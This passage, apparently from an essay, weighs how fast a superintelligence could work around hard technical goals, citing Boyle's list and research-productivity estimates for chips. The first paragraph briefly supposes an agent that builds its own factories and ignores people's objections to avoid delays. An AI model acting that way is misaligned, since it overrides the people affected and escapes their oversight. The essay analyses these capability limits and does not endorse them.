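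That answers the claim that such an agent would be helpless without perfect foresight, but it doesn't show that the trials would be quick. The author expects experiments in nanotechnology to be fast or cheap. This is plausible for reactions that finish in a fraction of a second, but not for testing whether a building can survive decades of weather. Reaching agreement also takes time, and a superhuman negotiator might shorten the talks without removing the opposing interests. An agent that built its own factories or ignored other people's objections would face fewer of these delays.

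People may also have found the easiest detours already. The Adam Smith Institute's *Robert Boyle and the future* uses Boyle's list to argue against the idea that people have already picked the "low-hanging fruit". The list shows that people in the 1660s could not have judged which goals would turn out to be reachable, but it doesn't show that the remaining goals are as easy as those already met. The seven unmet items have either resisted more than three centuries of effort or attracted little effort because they looked hopeless, so the success rate for the whole list probably overstates the chances for any one of them.

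New discoveries can also create detours. Electricity made both the lamp and the motor possible, and nuclear physics let people turn one metal into another, which alchemists had failed to do with chemistry. The supply of detours therefore needn't shrink, although each one may take more work to find.

Processors, the defenders' own example, have taken more and more research to improve. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated in 2020 that maintaining the regular doubling of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Engineers found ways around each obstacle for half a century, but only because companies kept funding a larger search. A superintelligence that could run millions of copies of itself could conduct a much larger one, until the search needed more new factories and test chips than it could build.
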